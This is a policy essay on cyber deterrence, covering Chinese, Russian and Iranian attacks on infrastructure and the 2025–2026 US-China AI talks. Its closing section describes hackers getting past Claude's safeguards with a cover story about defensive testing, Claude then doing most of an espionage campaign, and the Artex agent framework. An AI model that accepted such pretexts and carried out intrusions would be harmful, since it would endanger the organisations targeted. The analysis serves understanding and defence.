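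Punishment is less likely to work. If China wants this access for a war over Taiwan, it may be willing to accept sanctions to keep it. Governments have also let past threats lapse when they had other priorities. Vish recalls that in 2021 President Biden warned Russia to stop sheltering ransomware gangs. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Washington concentrated on punishing the invasion, and by 2023 ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had surged again.

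Punishment also has to stop if the other side complies. Export controls are poorly suited to this. The United States already restricts chip sales to China because the two compete over AI, and it might well keep doing so even if Volt Typhoon disappeared. American officials would also struggle to tell whether the hackers had left. Without some way to check, Washington could not credibly promise to reward China for withdrawing.

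### What diplomacy has achieved

The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi on commercial espionage is the main precedent. How much it contributed to the reported fall in Chinese theft is disputed. FireEye dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and thought changes inside China had contributed along with American pressure.

In 2018 former NSA director Keith Alexander still called Chinese theft of American intellectual property "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". McAuliffe and Mulvenon repeat an estimate of more than $400 billion a year, but a single total cannot show whether theft rose or fell after 2015.

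The agreement contained no promise about hidden access to power grids or water systems. Vish notes that all members of the United Nations, including China, have endorsed a peacetime norm against deliberately harming civilian critical infrastructure. China could argue that it follows this norm as long as it does not use its access to cause harm.

Neither of the two understandings that Trump and Xi reached in late 2026 appears to limit cyberattacks on infrastructure. The two governments had agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) relays anonymous reports that AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American agenda for Xi's visit to Washington in September. Beijing reportedly wanted to reopen the question of chip export controls.

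The public wording from September, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is much more general. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same words but kept the term AI. Neither quoted passage mentions cyberattacks or infrastructure. The summit outcomes reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) include a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, but nothing on hacking.

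The channel might cover an AI agent that escaped its operators' control and damaged a power grid, but probably not human hackers hiding in the same grid. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. That was still unclear in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A working channel could reduce that danger, but both sides could still keep their hidden access.

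After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their November understanding was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he described it, the agreement requires human control over decisions to attack but does not restrict targets, so a Chinese or American commander could personally order an attack on a water system without violating it. Planting hidden access might not count as a major military action, and an intelligence service might not consider itself bound by a rule for the military.

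*Before parity* proposes that the United States reaffirm that Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure crosses a red line, and commit to the same restraint itself. It also predicts that serious talks on controlling AI will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities, as nuclear talks had to wait for the Soviet Union to catch up. This is close to the argument for mutual vulnerability, since the stronger side would bargain only once the other could match it.

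Any such deal would have to ban either access or disruption. A ban on access would offer more protection, but neither government could be sure that the other was complying. Breaches of a ban on disruption would be much easier to notice, although the hidden access would stay in place.

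## Russia's attacks on Ukraine and its conduct towards NATO countries

China and the United States can each do the other serious harm, but Russia's opponents differ in their ability to retaliate. Ukraine has limited means of retaliating through computer networks, while NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and 30 European countries, has extensive means. If mutual vulnerability restrains attackers, it would lead Russia to reserve its worst cyberattacks for Ukraine. Russia mostly did so for ten years, but in December 2025 hackers linked to Russian intelligence tried to sabotage the energy system of Poland, a NATO member.

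A weakness of this comparison is that Russia has fought Ukraine in one form or another since seizing Crimea in 2014, so it has had much more to gain from damaging Ukraine than from damaging a country it was not fighting.

### The main attacks on Ukraine

| Date | Target | Effect | Who blamed Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | European Union and United States, 2020 |
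| 17 December 2016 | A substation near Kyiv | The city lost about a fifth of its power for about an hour | European Union and United States, 2020 |
| 27 June 2017 | Ukrainian companies and government offices (NotPetya) | Wiped computers in more than 60 countries | United States, Britain and others, February 2018 |
| 24 February 2022 | Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network | Disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | European Union, United States, Britain and others, May 2022 |

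In 2015 the hackers stole passwords months before the attack, then took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers while the staff watched. They also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout. Engineers restored the power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

The 2016 attack was more automated. Its malware, Industroyer, sent commands in the grid's own control protocols. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the hackers had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment, so that engineers might damage the grid when they switched it back on. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the two blackouts and NotPetya. Security researchers call their unit Sandworm.

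The attack on Viasat began about an hour before Russian troops invaded. Hackers got into the satellite network's management system and overwrote the memory of customers' modems. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but the attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which kept generating, and knocked thousands of internet customers in France offline. A senior Ukrainian cyber official, Victor Zhora, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had relied mainly on landlines. The harm to bystanders in NATO countries is therefore better established than the harm to Ukraine's defence.

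### NotPetya and the fear of spread

NotPetya started in the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. Once inside a network, it spread on its own, partly by using EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. It also stole passwords from infected computers, which let it reach machines already patched against EternalBlue.

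NotPetya then spread through foreign companies' Ukrainian offices into their networks elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser during the attack, later confirmed a rough official estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The drug company Merck reported losses of about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and Maersk up to $300 million, so most of the total was spread across many other victims.

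Some of the victims were Russian. The state-controlled oil company Rosneft reported an attack, but it switched to a backup system and kept producing oil. The steelmaker Evraz also reported an attack, and Home Credit, a consumer lender, had to stop serving customers in Russia. No reliable public total exists for Russian losses.

In 2003 American officials called off a planned cyberattack on Iraq's banks, largely because they feared it would spread. In 2017 the GRU released NotPetya, a self-spreading program, in Ukraine, where companies did business with Russia. Its officers may not have foreseen the damage to Russia, or they may have foreseen and accepted it. The public evidence does not settle which. Economic entanglement failed to restrain them in either case. Greater exposure might restrain an attacker who would otherwise accept damage to its own economy, but it cannot restrain one who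 does not expect that damage because it misjudges how far the weapon will spread.

Russia's later weapons were easier to contain than NotPetya. HermeticWiper, which hackers used against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion, came with a worm that spread only within local networks, and the Viasat malware attacked modems. Russian planners may have learned from NotPetya, but they also had good reason to avoid drawing NATO into the war, so their caution is not clear evidence that they feared for Russian companies.

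Moscow could also have learned from NotPetya in 2017 that accidentally damaging companies in NATO countries brought fairly light consequences. The attack cost those companies a great deal of money, but their governments took almost eight months to blame Russia and then responded mainly with sanctions and indictments.

### What Russia has done to NATO members

Most of Russia's known activity against NATO members has been espionage, political interference and small disruptions. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's computer emergency team, describes Turla, a hacking operation that has collected intelligence since at least 2004. Its targets in France include ministries, diplomats and the defence sector. Turla belongs to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, which also spies abroad. The GRU interfered in the 2016 American election, and in 2017 it stole and leaked emails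 from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign.

Groups that present themselves as volunteers carry out many of the disruptions. Two pro-Russian groups, KillNet and NoName057(16), have repeatedly flooded Ukrainian and Western websites with junk traffic (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam for about four hours, and Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian actors. Hurel and Mott note that states can outsource operations to such groups formally or tacitly.

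Western officials have also accused Russia of physical sabotage in NATO countries. They blamed the GRU for parcels that caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham in July 2024, which Russia denied. If the officials are right, Russia was willing to risk bringing down a cargo plane, so general caution towards NATO cannot explain why it has not used cyberattacks to cause blackouts in member countries.

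The pattern has had exceptions. In April 2015, eight months before the first blackout caused by a cyberattack in Ukraine, hackers posing as Islamic State supporters took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and damaged its equipment. France officially blamed the GRU in 2025. But no NATO member is publicly known to have suffered a blackout from a Russian cyberattack.

### The attack on Poland's energy system

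According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, hackers attacked numerous wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant on 29 December 2025. The plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The hackers used two data-wiping programs, DynoWiper and LazyWiper.

*Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* explains that the hackers got in through vulnerable internet-connected devices. They damaged remote terminal units, the equipment that passes readings and commands between an energy site and the people who control it. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the affected sites remotely. European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks* reports that the electricity supply was not interrupted.

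In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign's hackers had also attacked a second heat and power plant, in the same month as the first. They reached its control network through a private mobile data connection, a route that investigators had not seen attackers use before. *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Through APN* (Muncaster, 2026) also describes this route. The Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Polish authorities blamed the hackers for shutting down a turbine at the second plant, and that 50,000 people could have lost their heating (Antipov, 2026, *Власти Польши обвинили русских хакеров в отключении турбины на ТЭЦ*).

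Investigators agreed that Russia was responsible for the December attacks but disagreed about which agency carried them out. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska had traced them to a group linked to the FSB's Centre 16, while the security firms ESET and Dragos, with moderate confidence, blamed a different group, Sandworm. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). A government can decide whether to punish Russia without knowing which agency was responsible, but the answer matters to defenders because Centre 16, which also runs Turla, is known for espionage. If it will also wipe control systems, defenders take a greater risk when they assume that its other intrusions are only spying.

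The attack on Poland broke the earlier pattern more in its intent than in its effects. Until then, Russia had aimed its destructive midwinter attacks on energy at Ukraine. Britain said the attack had failed but could have left 500,000 people without power, according to B.T.'s *EU og Storbritannien giver Rusland ansvar for cyberangreb i Europa* (2026). CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for customers who get heat from the large plant. If Britain is right, Poles kept their electricity because the attack failed, so the lack of power cuts is not evidence of Russian restraint.

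Another possible explanation is that the hackers wanted to frighten Poland without causing a large blackout. Many of their targets were small renewable sites, and cutting the operators' connection to a wind farm does not stop it from generating electricity. But this explanation does not fit the attacks on the two heat and power plants well, since losing heat in a Polish winter can endanger lives. Attacks on more than 30 sites are also hard to dismiss as an accident or the work of one reckless officer.

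The punishment was mild. Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions more than six months later, as part of a package that also covered election interference and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The list included senior leaders of the GRU, although both had blamed the FSB for the attack on Poland. In the simple model, p and q were high because Russia was identified and punished, but C was small. Tension has continued since, and Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, told Euronews (2026) in October 2026 that his country was in a digital war with Russia.

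### The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026

On 11 and 12 October 2026, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems at about 700 French shops. Food spoiled, and the authorities said at least 15 fires broke out. A second wave on 1 and 2 November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries. One Swedish supermarket found its units set to 50°C (James, 2026, *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*).

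The second wave also reached three sites of France's national blood service. James reports that the attackers changed the temperature setting on refrigeration units from the normal level of about −30°C to 110°C. Alarms alerted the staff, who regained control of the equipment or moved the stock, and the service lost no blood products. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the service, the attack came through a refrigeration supplier and did not target the service directly. The attackers may not have known that they were tampering with blood supplies.

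Many people suspected Russia at first. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, called it "a reasonable first suspect" in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026). *2 pro-Russian hacker groups claim attacks on European refrigeration systems* (News, 2026) reported claims of responsibility, although Martin wrote the same day that nobody had claimed the November wave. Such claims are weak evidence because these groups want publicity. *Moscow Denies It's Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported on 5 November that the Kremlin denied involvement.

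Four days later, France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attacks and promised consequences (Satter and Stargardter, 2026, *French officials accuse Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*). The evidence included fragments of Farsi text, hacking tools, and infrastructure that the same unit had used to scout other industrial equipment (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). The tools and infrastructure are stronger evidence than the text, which is easier to fake. France summoned Iran's ambassador, said it would seek European sanctions, and requested international arrest warrants.

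France's report does not cover the November wave, so it is unclear whether Russia, Iran or someone else attacked the blood service and the shops outside France. Some signs suggest a single Iranian campaign. Uren (2026) recounts in *Iranian Hacks With Russian Characteristics* that freezers failed at six or more American military bases in August, and Sabin reports that investigators suspected Iran. But the October attacks also showed other hackers that refrigeration controls were an easy target. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) describes attackers using exposed management interfaces to change defrost cycles and temperatures, which does not require a sophisticated weapon. Sabin found no clear evidence that the attackers had used AI.

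These attacks are therefore not evidence that Russia has become bolder towards NATO. They illustrate the problem that Baliga and colleagues modelled, in which one country's reputation for aggression helps others avoid blame for their own attacks. Uren thought the attacks "felt very Russian" and was surprised when France named Iran. Many attackers are never named. According to Radar Digital's *Europe records 16 incidents* (2026), DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, counted 11 cyber and five physical incidents in Europe in one month, and only three of the 16 had a publicly named culprit.

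### Why Ukraine has suffered more

Ukraine suffered the blackouts and NATO members did not, which is consistent with Russia fearing retaliation. However, Ukraine has retaliated too. Two days after the 2022 invasion began, its digital minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", whose online channel soon had about 300,000 subscribers. Saito and colleagues describe the group's attacks on Russian banks, pharmacies, food delivery services and the Moscow stock exchange. These attacks did not stop Russia, but Russia had little reason to expect that holding back its own would end Ukraine's while the war went on. Without records of Russian deliberations like those from Washington in 2016, nobody can say how much fear of a retaliatory cyberattack has influenced Moscow.

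NATO's promise of collective defence is a better explanation. Its members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and in 2014 they declared that a cyberattack could qualify. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could do little to Russia alone, yet they have had no blackouts like Ukraine's. This suggests that the alliance's military power protects them more than their own ability to retaliate with cyberattacks does. NATO membership did not prevent the flood of junk traffic against Estonia in 2007, three years after the country joined, or the attack on Poland. The alliance has never specified how much damage would trigger a joint response, which leaves Russia room to test the limit.

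Georgia complicates both explanations. It is outside NATO and much weaker than Russia, which invaded it in 2008. In 2019 the GRU knocked thousands of Georgian websites offline and disrupted television broadcasts, but it is not known to have cut off the power. Being unable to retaliate doesn't seem to be enough to make a country a target of the worst attacks. Russia also has to want to cause that much damage, and its desire to do so has been strongest in Ukraine.

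Cyberattacks have mattered less since 2022 than many people expected because Russia could do more damage with missiles. In November 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian strikes had left more than 10 million Ukrainians without electricity, over 40 times the number of customers who lost power in the 2015 cyberattack. A month earlier, Sandworm had caused a blackout through a substation's control system while missiles were hitting power stations across the country. The public learned of that cyberattack only a year later, from the security firm Mandiant. But the availability of missiles cannot explain why Russia has spared NATO members. Firing missiles at Poland would risk a war with the whole alliance, so a deniable cyberattack ought to be more useful there than in Ukraine.

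Good defences have also prevented some attacks. In April 2022 Ukrainian specialists, helped by ESET and Microsoft, stopped Sandworm from using a new version of Industroyer against an energy company. But defences have not been reliable enough to explain the whole difference. In December 2023 hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers. In NATO countries, the Polish wind farms and the refrigeration systems were easy to break into. Russia could presumably have exploited many similar weak points during the ten years in which it attacked Ukraine's grid and left NATO's alone.

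The most plausible explanation is that Russia had far more to gain in Ukraine, and that NATO's military power made it cautious about attacking member countries. The attack on Poland shows that this caution has limits. Mutual vulnerability in cyberspace may also have made Russia more cautious, but the record can be explained without it.

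## Iran's attacks on American and British utilities in the 2026 war

Iran was already at war when its hackers attacked American utilities in 2026, whereas Russia has had reason to avoid a war with NATO. The United States and Israel had begun large-scale airstrikes on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran could not match either country in the air or in cyberspace, but they were already bombing it, so the threat of punishment deterred it much less.

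### Exchanges before the war

The first major attack in this rivalry was on Iran. Stuxnet took over the industrial controllers at the Natanz enrichment plant, changed the speed of the centrifuges until many failed, and showed the operators normal readings. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to computers in other countries.

From late 2011 to 2013, hackers flooded the websites of 46 American banks and other financial companies with junk traffic, at times locking customers out of their accounts. A group posing as Islamist activists claimed responsibility, but in 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards. In August 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, four months after a similar program had wiped computers in Iran's oil industry. In a document that Edward Snowden leaked, NSA analysts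 concluded that Iran had learned from the attack it suffered.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off airstrikes at the last moment, saying they would have killed about 150 people. According to press reports, Cyber Command instead attacked Iranian computers used to control missiles and plan attacks on oil tankers. Valeriano and Jensen's idea that cyberattacks can replace riskier military action fits this case well. But the calm ended three months later, when drones and missiles struck Saudi oil plants and Washington blamed Iran.

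Iranian hackers attacked American utilities in November 2023, during Israel's war in Gaza. A group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which American agencies link to the Revolutionary Guards, compromised at least 75 industrial controllers and left anti-Israeli messages on their screens. The United States imposed sanctions on six Iranian officials.

### The record in 2026

Officials have confirmed much of what happened in 2026, but they have been slower to name the attackers.

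| When | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hackers wiped devices at the medical technology company Stryker | The company confirmed an attack; an Iran-linked group claimed it |
| From March | Hackers disrupted industrial controllers at several kinds of American utility | Seven American agencies, which blame an Iranian-affiliated group |
| July | Attacks hit water systems in at least 12 states | Officials confirm attacks; unnamed government sources blame Iran |
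| July | A small British generator shut down for four days | Britain confirms an incident; newspapers blame Iran |
| September | Attacks spread to electricity and telecommunications networks | Press reports |
| 30 November | Hackers were targeting water and energy controllers in both countries | A security company |

The attack on Stryker disrupted the company's orders, manufacturing and shipping. A group called Handala said it had wiped more than 200,000 devices in revenge for a strike on an Iranian school. The group had good reason to exaggerate that number.

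The firmest official account is a warning from the FBI and partner agencies, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first published on 7 April, the day before a ceasefire began. The hackers exploited programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to cause disruption inside the United States, probably in response to the fighting. Victims included local governments, water systems and energy companies, but only a few suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

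On 22 July, the agencies updated the warning to describe more dangerous attacks, in which the hackers had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. At one site, they left the normal process running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits.

By then the ceasefire had collapsed. In its final days, Iran struck commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz and the United States retaliated with two rounds of strikes (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). Late in July, hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, according to state officials cited in McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Segal and Ferren report that operators in several states could not monitor or control their systems, which led to a loss of water pressure. The Brussels Times'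 *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026) adds that the attacks in the United States caused flooding.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 water systems that hackers targeted in July 2026. This overstates how many lost service, since not every targeted system did. According to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, some utilities had to run equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water. TechRadar described the attribution as uncertain, although American intelligence agencies reportedly thought Iran was the likely culprit.

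The evidence is weaker in the British case. The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-linked hackers had shut down a power plant for four days. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at a generator but did not blame Iran. Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) reports that he called the generator "tiny" and said nobody had lost power.

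Iranian hackers extended their campaign to electricity and telecommunications networks in September, according to NBC News reporting that Segal and Ferren cite. No known large outage followed. France later blamed the Revolutionary Guards for the October refrigeration attacks, so the campaign also seems to have reached a country that was not bombing Iran.

In November, a fault in the American air traffic control system grounded flights nationwide, and several large banks had online outages. The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief* reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied that the country was "under systemic attack" and said officials had found no evidence linking the failures to hackers. The next day, 18 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iran and its proxies had targeted American transport, healthcare, water, energy and finance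 during the war. He said the incidents had mostly caused limited, local disruption at poorly secured industrial systems, and he did not connect them to the November failures.

The most recent evidence is *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It traces CyberAv3ngers' shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls, at water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. On 4 December, Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) described this as a new campaign, whereas Unit 42 called it sustained. If Unit 42 is right, months of American bombing and public warnings had not stopped the hackers.

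The hackers also began preparing well before the war. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's finding that they had spent 18 months building and rotating a network of rented servers. The FBI's list includes seven internet addresses that the hackers were already using in January 2025, before Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June. The war therefore does not explain why Iran wanted the capability, though it may explain when Iran did the most damage.

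### What AI contributed

In August the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies warned in *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The agencies said the scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. They judged that AI had greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools for industrial systems.

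They did not name the hackers. Segal and Ferren list the warning among stories about Iranian operations, and the FBI had already seen Iranian hackers target one of the same Siemens models. But many hackers might be interested in such common equipment, so the overlap is weak evidence that Iran was responsible.

The AI-written scripts also do not account for the known damage. The agencies thought the hackers were mainly studying targets, testing tools and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

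Exposure to the internet explains the attacks much better than AI does. The FBI and its partners found that the Iranian hackers used the manufacturers' own engineering software to connect to poorly configured controllers that anyone could reach online. According to IntelFusions, they did not need custom malware. AI could help such a group adapt to unfamiliar equipment or attack more sites at once, but taking the controllers off the public internet would block this route whether a person or an AI system had written the attack script.

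### Cyber operations against Iran, and the American response

American cyber operations against Iran began with the war. In early March, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had acted first to disrupt Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond. The Financial Times reported that Israel had been hacking into Tehran's traffic cameras for years and used them to help track Khamenei. On the first day of the war, someone hijacked a popular Iranian prayer app and sent its users messages urging soldiers to defect.

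These operations mostly supported the bombing, and Caine did not say how much damage they did on their own. The Iranian government also restricts internet access during crises, so outsiders cannot easily tell which disruptions were American or Israeli. Israel's suspected operations had gone further in June 2025, when Predatory Sparrow, a group that many researchers link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. The group also took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and moved it where nobody could spend it.

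The public American response to the attacks on utilities was mainly defensive. In March the Environmental Protection Agency urged water systems to strengthen their security, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026). The joint warning followed in April. Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT* reports CISA's later appeal to remove exposed controllers from the internet as soon as possible, and in August the agency published guidance on how to do so. The Justice Department had also seized websites in March, including Handala's, that Iranian intelligence used to publicise its hacks.

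Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force helped write the joint warning and may have secretly attacked the hackers, but the group kept operating. Its servers had been in place for months before the war, so persistent engagement did not prevent it from preparing, although the damage might have been worse without American operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett would also count taking a controller offline as seizing the initiative. The United States was slow to do this. Hackers targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July, three months after the joint warning.

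Britain responded even more cautiously. According to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*, the government briefed company leaders on how to protect their equipment. Britain had not publicly accused Iran, so it had no obvious basis for publicly punishing it.

### Why bombing weakens the threat of punishment

In the simple model, war lowers C, the extra harm that retaliation would do. Suppose Iran is considering an attack that would disrupt American water systems. The numbers are again invented.

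| Situation | B | p | q | C | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water disruption in peacetime | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 8 | Holds back |
| Water disruption under bombardment | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 | Attacks |
| Attack that kills many civilians, under bombardment | 15 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 40 | 32.4 | Holds back |

The value of the attack and the chance that the United States identifies Iran and responds are the same in the first two rows. The rows differ only in how much extra harm the response would do to Iran. The United States might have bombed Iran over a serious attack in peacetime, but during the war it was already bombing Iran.

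War also raises B. Disrupting a town's water supply could make American voters feel the effects of the war and let a battered Iranian government show that it could hit back, even though it would not stop an American bomber. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer writing in *Thought for the week*, describes open war as a "green light" for state cyberattacks.

The last row shows why Iran may still have had reason to avoid some attacks: the United States could do more to it. In March, Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz. A cyberattack that killed many Americans might have led him to carry out such threats.

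The ceasefire from 8 April to 8 July is an imperfect test of this reasoning. Iran could have lost the truce by attacking, and the largest known wave of attacks on water systems did come after the fighting resumed. But the FBI's list shows that the hackers were still contacting American controllers in May and June. The truce was also only partial, since an American naval blockade was in place for much of it and the US carried out airstrikes in May. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno 2026) concluded that the water attacks took months to prepare, so their timing may reflect preparation as much as the end of the ceasefire.

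Britain fits the model less well. It was not bombing Iran, though it had let the United States use British bases for what it called defensive operations (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). Iran therefore had more to lose by provoking Britain than by provoking a country already attacking it. If Iran did shut down the generator, it probably expected a weak response, and the response was weak. The Telegraph suggested that the main purpose was to demonstrate access to critical infrastructure, and a tiny plant would be a fairly safe place to do that.

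### Why the damage stayed limited

Iran had strong motives to attack and little reason to fear punishment for ordinary disruption, yet its known attacks caused no regional blackout or prolonged loss of water to a large city. Iran may have been unable to do more, defenders may have contained the damage, or Iran's leaders may have feared the consequences of a worse attack.

There is good evidence that Iran was unable to do more damage. The hackers mostly reached equipment that its owners had left exposed, and the FBI and its partners described the hackers' interest in other manufacturers' controllers as opportunistic. Mullin's testimony also supports this explanation. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, so even 100 successful attacks would affect a very small share of them. Causing a regional blackout would require coordinated access to much better protected networks.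 Iran's government had little reason to save such access for later when its leader had just been killed, though it might have done so.

Iran's abilities were improving, however. Disabling an alarm without stopping the process takes more understanding of a plant than defacing a screen. AI tools that reduce the need for expertise could make attackers' lack of it a less dependable limit, whoever wrote the scripts that the agencies found in August.

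Defences did more to limit the damage than to keep the hackers out. The exposed controllers in the United States were a clear failure of prevention, but utilities switched to manual operation, and the British grid easily absorbed the loss of one small generator. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who thought four days could count as a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. He also wanted to know whether the attackers could have moved from the plant to other parts of the grid.

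The evidence that fear of heavier bombing restrained Iran is mostly circumstantial. Iran knew that the bombing could get worse, and its known cyberattacks stayed well below the level of mass casualties. But there is no public record of Iranian leaders rejecting a more destructive cyberattack for this reason. Their hackers also accepted some risk of killing people by disabling emergency shutdowns at a working utility, which counts against this explanation. Iran was not cautious outside cyberspace either. It had attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and at the November hearing the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, warned of increased Iranian plotting to kill people inside the United States.

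Iran's limited ability and the utilities' capacity to recover therefore explain the limited damage better than fear of retaliation does. Fear may have ruled out the worst attacks, but Iran does not seem to have had the access to carry them out. American superiority in cyberspace did not protect small water utilities from Iran, a much weaker enemy, during the war.

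## Intrusion campaigns run largely by AI

AI-written scripts played at most a small part in Iran's known attacks on utilities, but AI agents did most of the hacking in two espionage campaigns linked to China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported the first campaign in November 2025 and called the hackers GTG-1002. The security company CrowdStrike reported the second in October 2026 and attributed it to a group it calls Vapor Panda.

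### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

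To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers pretended to be a cybersecurity firm running a defensive test, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The hackers gave Claude targets and mostly standard hacking tools, and Claude explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them and sorted the stolen data.

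Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the people mattered, because choosing which ministry to attack is one decision, while scanning its network takes thousands of small actions.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results.

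Anthropic stood to benefit from its report, which advertised Claude's abilities and the company's skill at catching misuse, though Anthropic also admitted that a simple cover story had defeated the safeguards. Outside researchers complained that the company had published no technical evidence for them to check. Anthropic's account of the AI's role deserves more confidence than its account of who the hackers were, because it had records of what they asked Claude to do.

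### Artex and Vapor Panda

Vapor Panda used Artex, free software that lets AI agents carry out most of a break-in. A Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released it in the summer of 2026 to help organisations test their own defences. According to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026), Artex can work with any large language model. Li removed the original in October after hackers began to abuse it, and denied responsibility for their crimes.

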